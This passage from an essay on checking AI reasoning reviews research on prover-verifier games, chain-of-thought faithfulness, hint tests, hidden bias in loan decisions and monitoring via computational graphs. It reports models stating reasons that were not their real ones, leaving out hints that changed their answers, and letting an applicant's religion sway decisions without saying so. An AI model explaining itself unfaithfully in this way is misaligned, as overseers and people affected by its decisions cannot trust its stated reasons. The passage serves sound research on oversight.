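| Method | Which provers the soundness guarantee covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier, as in self-proving models | Every prover, on every question | A definition of the correct answer and a proof that the verifier is sound |
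| Prover-verifier game at its equilibrium | Every prover of the kind the game allows | Training that actually reaches the equilibrium |
| Verifier from a real prover-verifier game | None beyond the provers and attacks in training and testing | How closely future provers resemble those |
| Prover-estimator debate | Dishonest provers, on average over questions | An estimator with enough computing power, and correct human judgement of the smallest claims |

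The second and third rows are easy to confuse. The equilibrium theorem is correct, but Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. Their larger verifier withstood 8,000 steps of attack, which shows only that those particular attacks would need more than 8,000 steps to succeed. A stronger prover, or one that trains for longer, may still succeed, as with models trained against process reward models.

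The guarantee in the first row only partly holds when a person replaces the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc assumed an idealized verifier and independent rounds, whereas people make mistakes. An operator who takes "capacity" to mean breaking strength in one round will probably make the same mistake in the next, in which case further questions about the lift will not halve the chance of error.

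## A valid argument and the model's actual reasons

The fourth premise of the argument for a small checker is that the reader relies on the same conclusion that the checker accepted. This premise fails if a summary drops a condition, or if the reader takes a valid proof to show something it doesn't.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation as it added 36 and 59. One part worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while another part calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools. Written out, that method gives 6 + 9 = 15, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 for the tens, and so 95. A kernel would accept every step. The steps prove that 36 + 59 = 95, but they don't describe how the model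 found the answer.

### Two reasons to check an argument

When a crane operator asks whether a lift is permitted, a proof that 140 is less than 150 answers the question if the facts are right, even if the model guessed the total or copied it instead of calculating it. But a bank that asks why a model rejected a loan application is asking about the model itself. It needs the model's actual reason to judge whether the decision was fair and how the model will treat the next applicant, and a valid argument about the applicant's finances may not contain that reason.

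A valid argument is easy to mistake for the model's actual reasons when the model makes a choice and then proves something about it. Say a building firm asks a model to choose between two cranes, both strong enough for the job. The model chooses crane A because it comes first in the list, and attaches a valid proof that A meets the safety rule. The firm can rely on A's capacity. But the same proof would have worked for crane B, so capacity wasn't why the model chose A, and it may switch to B if somebody reorders the list.

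*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports real cases of this kind. The researchers gave models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that changed the decision but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A step checker could easily pass both arguments, because how much weight the ratio deserves is a matter of judgement.

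One such pair proves little, because a model's decisions vary anyway. Over 2,500 applications, however, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that checking the arguments one at a time could not have revealed. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

Researchers still often treat the chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning. These included 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

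### How often the written reasons are the real ones

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues list four requirements: each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the steps include every important cause, and the reasoning is sound. A step checker tests only soundness. Soundness isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, because if a model's reasoning was bad, an accurate record of it contains bad steps.

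The usual test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on a new question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

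In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In 10,276 cases a hint in the text appeared to change the answer to that option, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on it:

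| Hint in the question | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

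These figures look much better than those from 2025, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The measured rate also depends on the choice of judge. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points.

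The final answer shown to the user may be less faithful than the full reasoning. A cruder keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but final answers are usually short and may leave out the hint for that reason alone.

#### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't report everything that happens in a neural network. When they ran their own version of the test on three small models, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint didn't mention it. In many settings, replacing those chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, so in those cases the chain had influenced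 the answer despite leaving out the hint.

They also sampled many chains for each question, expecting that an incomplete account would sometimes include the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma mentioned it was close to 90%. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples hardly helped. Even the best result is modest, because a reader normally sees only one chain, and if every question were alike, a 13% chance of a mention in each chain would be enough to reach 90% over 16.

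The objection is still a good one, and it suggests measuring how much an explanation tells the reader instead of looking for one missing item. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict behaviour. A predictor, itself a language model, sees another model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. It then predicts that model's answer about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

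```
score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, so its own explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides.

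But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle is a good argument for the first choice, but evidently not the reason the model made it.

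#### The newest models

Most of the evidence on recent commercial models comes from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None of the three companies reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations, and that it can do far more tasks without written reasoning.

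*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that on hard enough tasks a model has to use the chain of thought as working memory, so at least some of its real reasoning must appear there. When a model can do a task without the chain, the text need not match the computation. The range of such tasks is growing, which is a bad sign for the chain of thought as an explanation.

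### Predicting errors from the computation

If the text is an unreliable guide to what the model did, researchers can look at the computation itself. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried this at Meta on Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They replaced parts of the network with substitutes trained to do the same work using only a few active "features" at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as multiplication.
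2. For each step the model wrote, a program traced which words and features influenced the output and how strongly, and recorded the result as a graph.
3. The program reduced each graph to a list of measurements, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected.
4. A classifier learned from labelled examples to predict from these measurements whether the step was wrong.

Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random faulty step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%. The last column shows the share of correct steps the new method would flag if set to catch 95% of the faulty ones.

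| Task | Best earlier method | New method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| School word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

The method clearly finds something in the computation that earlier methods missed, but on word problems it would raise far too many false alarms to serve as a strict checker. It also transfers badly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 45.8% on true-or-false expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together mostly fixed this, but a new subject would presumably need its own examples. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for routine use and present it as a research tool.

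In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct an error. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the second 7, and got 105. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147.

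A kernel tests whether a step follows from its premises, while Meta's method estimates whether the computation behind the step resembles computations that usually go wrong. Meta's method therefore needs the model's weights and can't assess a step that a person typed. It can also misjudge a valid step, which a kernel could confirm with a proof.

The method also doesn't test faithfulness, because its training labels mark whether each step is correct, not whether it matches the model's internal computation. If Llama wrote out the school method for 36 + 59 but used a lookup table internally, each step should still be labeled "correct". *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses similar graphs to look for differences between the written reasoning and the internal computation, which is closer to what the bank wants to know.

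### Misleading with true statements

An argument with no false steps can mislead even a reader who cares only whether the conclusion is true. It can omit a relevant fact, such as the kink in the cable example, or it can answer a different question. Asked whether the lift is permitted, a reasoner could prove that the total capacity, 140 kN, exceeds the load of 120 kN. A hurried reader may take this as a yes, although the rule requires a capacity of 150 kN.

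When a question is vague, a reasoner can choose the interpretation that supports the answer it is biased toward. Suppose a firm asks which of two cranes is better for a job. Crane A costs £900 to hire and needs six hours, while crane B costs £1,100 and needs four. The reasoner can justify choosing A by proving that it is cheaper to hire, or B by proving that it is faster. A checker would accept either proof, although neither shows which crane is better for the firm.

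As with Comparator, the firm could guard against this by fixing the target statement before the reasoner starts. The step checker would accept only a proof of that statement or of its negation. For example, the target might be that A has the lower total cost, including a crew at £150 an hour. A costs 900 + 6 × 150 = £1,800 and B costs 1,100 + 4 × 150 = £1,700, so the reasoner can prove only that the statement is false. If nobody can agree on a target, the reader could ask a second reasoner to argue for the other crane. If both arguments pass, the choice depends on something the premises leave open.

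A fixed target does not prevent omissions, so the checker could also require the argument to account for every item on a fixed list of facts. The reasoner would have to use each fact or prove that it makes no difference. With the kink on the list, the rule would work like this:

| Load | Required capacity | Total with the kink | Total without it | May the argument ignore the kink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
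| 100 kN | 125 kN | 140 kN | 160 kN | Yes, because the lift is permitted either way |
| 120 kN | 150 kN | 140 kN | 160 kN | No, because the kink changes the answer |

The reasoner then has to prove that a fact is irrelevant, so its opinion about relevance is not enough. This protects only the facts on the list, which someone other than the reasoner has to write. For a long document, a separate model could draft the list before it sees the argument, but it might overlook the same fact as the reasoner.

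### What happens when training rewards valid steps

A developer with a good step checker will be tempted to use it in training by rewarding the model for each step that passes. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could make the chain of thought less informative about the model. Rewarding valid steps gives the model an incentive to write them whether or not it used them to reach the answer, while rewarding only the final answer gives it no incentive to make its reasoning look good. In the addition example, training on valid steps might teach a model to write out the carrying method more neatly while still using the lookup table.

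They present this as a risk, not an established result. They also note that supervising the reasoning could make models reason more safely, and that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of insight for a large gain in safety. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise considers it unclear whether supervising steps makes reasoning more faithful or only more useful.

Training that ignores the chain of thought may also make it less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. If that result is typical, training may reduce faithfulness whether or not it rewards the reasoning steps.

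Some researchers instead train for faithfulness directly. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, encourage information to pass from the question to the answer through the written reasoning rather than directly. They report that shortcuts became easier to see in the text and that, in some settings, the models also became less likely to follow wrong hints. *CRoS* (2026) reports that its "causality reward" improved both accuracy and faithfulness. Its hint test is fairly strict because it uses only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. Neither approach is equivalent to rewarding valid steps, since a model can depend on written reasoning that is wrong.

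The best way to address Korbak and colleagues' warning is to keep the proof separate from the reasoning, as in the Fermat project. Only the proof has to pass the check, so there is no need to reward tidy reasoning.

Keeping the reasoning separate from the proof is hard during training. Korbak and colleagues point out that when the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, rewarding a polished output can also change the reasoning. Using a different model to write the proof, as Kim and Lee did with their translator, avoids this problem. If the reasoner's own reward depends on whether the proof passes, training may still push it toward conclusions that are easy to prove. A fixed target statement limits this because the reasoner can't replace the question with an easier one.

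For questions with a formal answer, a separate proof therefore seems clearly better than rewarding each step of the chain of thought, because it gives the reader a stronger guarantee and does less to spoil the evidence about how the model reasons. A proof wouldn't help the bank, though, because no proof about an applicant's finances can establish why the model rejected the application. The bank would learn more by changing one sentence in each of many applications and rerunning the model.
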